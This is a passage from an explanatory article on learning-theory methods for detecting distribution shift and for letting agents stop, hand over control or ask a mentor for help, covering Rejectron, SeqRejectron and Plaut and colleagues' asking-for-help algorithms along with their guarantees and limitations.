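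Computation is another obstacle. Step 2 of Rejectron must find the rule that best fits an artificial dataset in which the new cases have reversed labels, and this can be very slow even for simple classes. To stop the rule from contradicting the real labels, the algorithm also repeats each labelled case *n* + 1 times, so 10,000 cases become about 100 million. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proves that PQ learning needs only an easier kind of learner, one that only has to tolerate label noise in one direction, and that the two tasks are equally hard. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan gave the first PQ algorithms for linear rules whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, again under assumptions about the training data.

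Practical versions lack the guarantee. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) trains neural networks or decision trees to agree with an existing classifier on its training data but disagree with it on new data. It repeats this with held-out familiar data in place of the new data, and treats a higher rate of disagreement on the new data as a sign of harmful shift. The test works with more than two classes and can detect some shifts from only ten new cases, but the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee any limit on the classifier's error rate.

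### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent's early actions affect which situations it meets later, so the situations are not independent of one another. Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to this setting in *Learning When to Stop*. An expert performs the task in both a training environment and a new one, where the same actions may have different effects. The learner has the expert's states and actions from training, but only the states from the new environment. For example, dashcam videos from another city show where experts drove but not their steering commands.

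The agent must rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, until it stops, it must perform about as well as the expert would have. Developers could run Rejectron separately at every step, but they would have to divide the permitted error among the steps. The data needed would then grow with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task would need about 10,000 times as many trajectories as a one-step task.

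The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by checking trajectories as a whole:

1. Keep every policy that matches the expert's actions in all the labelled trajectories.
2. Choose one of them as the base policy, which will control the agent.
3. Choose a small group of the others as validators, using the unlabelled trajectories to find a group that disagrees with the base policy early enough.
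4. Run the base policy, and stop as soon as any validator would act differently.

The expert's policy is among those kept in step 1, but nobody knows which one it is. The validators therefore have to stop the agent before almost any remaining policy would depart from the base policy. A small group can do this, by symmetry. Suppose developers draw 20 policies at random from the same pool and make one the challenger and the other 19 the validators. On any trajectory, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger has at most a 5% chance of being first. The minimax theorem from game theory turns this into a single way of drawing validators that works against every remaining policy. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task.

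For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, both the stopping rate in training and the extra cost shrink roughly in proportion to √(log |Π| / *n*), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *n* is the number of trajectories of each kind. The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. With a million policies and 100,000 trajectories of each kind, the theorem limits stops in training to 5.3% and the extra cost to about 22% of the maximum possible cost, at 95% confidence. If even the best candidate departs from the expert in a share Δ of trajectories, the bounds gain a term that grows with √Δ.

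Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 trajectories from each environment, repeated the experiment 20 times and replaced the theory's method for choosing validators with a faster approximation. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the agent rarely handed control to the expert in calm conditions but often did in the wind. Adding more validators soon made little difference.

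The unlabelled trajectories must show the expert at work in the new environment. Video of empty hospital corridors would not be enough, so someone has to perform the task there before the agent does.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

SeqRejectron's basic guarantee counts harm only until the agent stops. If a car halts in a motorway lane and another vehicle hits it, the collision doesn't count. This omission may be harmless for a question-answering system, because declining to answer leaves the user roughly where they were. But an agent already in motion has no neutral way to stop. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while carrying a patient doesn't make the patient safe.

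Whether stopping is safe can also depend on the setting. Goel and colleagues describe a car trained on dry roads that pulls over when it meets a blizzard, but pulling over on ice is itself an unfamiliar manoeuvre. Developers therefore need evidence about both the task and the fallback action in the new setting. Stopping usually causes fewer problems before a task begins than halfway through it, so an agent that can recognize an unsuitable task at the start has an advantage over one that can only interrupt it.

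The paper also considers handing control to an expert. It then counts penalties until the end of the task, including those the expert incurs after taking over, so an agent is penalized for entering a state from which even the expert can't recover. Goel and colleagues prove limits on this total too, so the agent both stops before making its next mistake and leaves the expert in a manageable position.

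Their model assumes that the expert takes over immediately. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if its driver needs five seconds to respond. To allow for such a delay, the system would have to predict the disagreement between policies five seconds in advance, and the theorem doesn't cover advance prediction.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An agent can also ask for advice and then continue. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't guarantee a good result, but one question to a mentor who knows the answer solves the problem.

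The main difficulty is deciding when to ask. An earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L* and any two situations,

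|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′).

This resembles the assumption that risk changes slowly with distance, but it concerns the danger of applying advice from one situation to another. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's actions, because an agent that avoids catastrophe doesn't learn how close it came.

The assumption alone is not enough. The paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, any agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible situations form 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and the agent can ask about only 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the other 9,000, where it is wrong about half the time. In the paper's construction with *L* = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe only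 0.0025% of the time on average, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

Safety becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the absence of catastrophes. The algorithm combines a learned policy with a check for familiarity:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a recorded situation within distance *r*, the agent takes it.
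3. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor, follows the advice and records it.
4. The agent also asks at random from time to time, to improve the learned policy.

The learned policy makes few mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each to *Lr*. If *Lr* is 0.01% and the agent makes 20 mistakes, they add at most 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With a suitable *r*, the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

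The 2025 paper extends this result to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier theories compare the two only in the situations the agent reaches, so an agent that has entered "Hell" counts as successful if it does its best there. Under Plaut and colleagues' measure, that agent falls further behind the mentor at every later step.

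The number of questions is a serious limitation. It grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *k* is the number of features describing each situation. Ignoring constants, an agent taking a million steps would ask on 3% of them with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. Starting with recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably.

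The result also depends on a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks for help. The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so a mentor who would make a fatal mistake in the new setting offers no protection there. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect novelty detector. If it classifies an unfamiliar situation as familiar, it won't ask for help.
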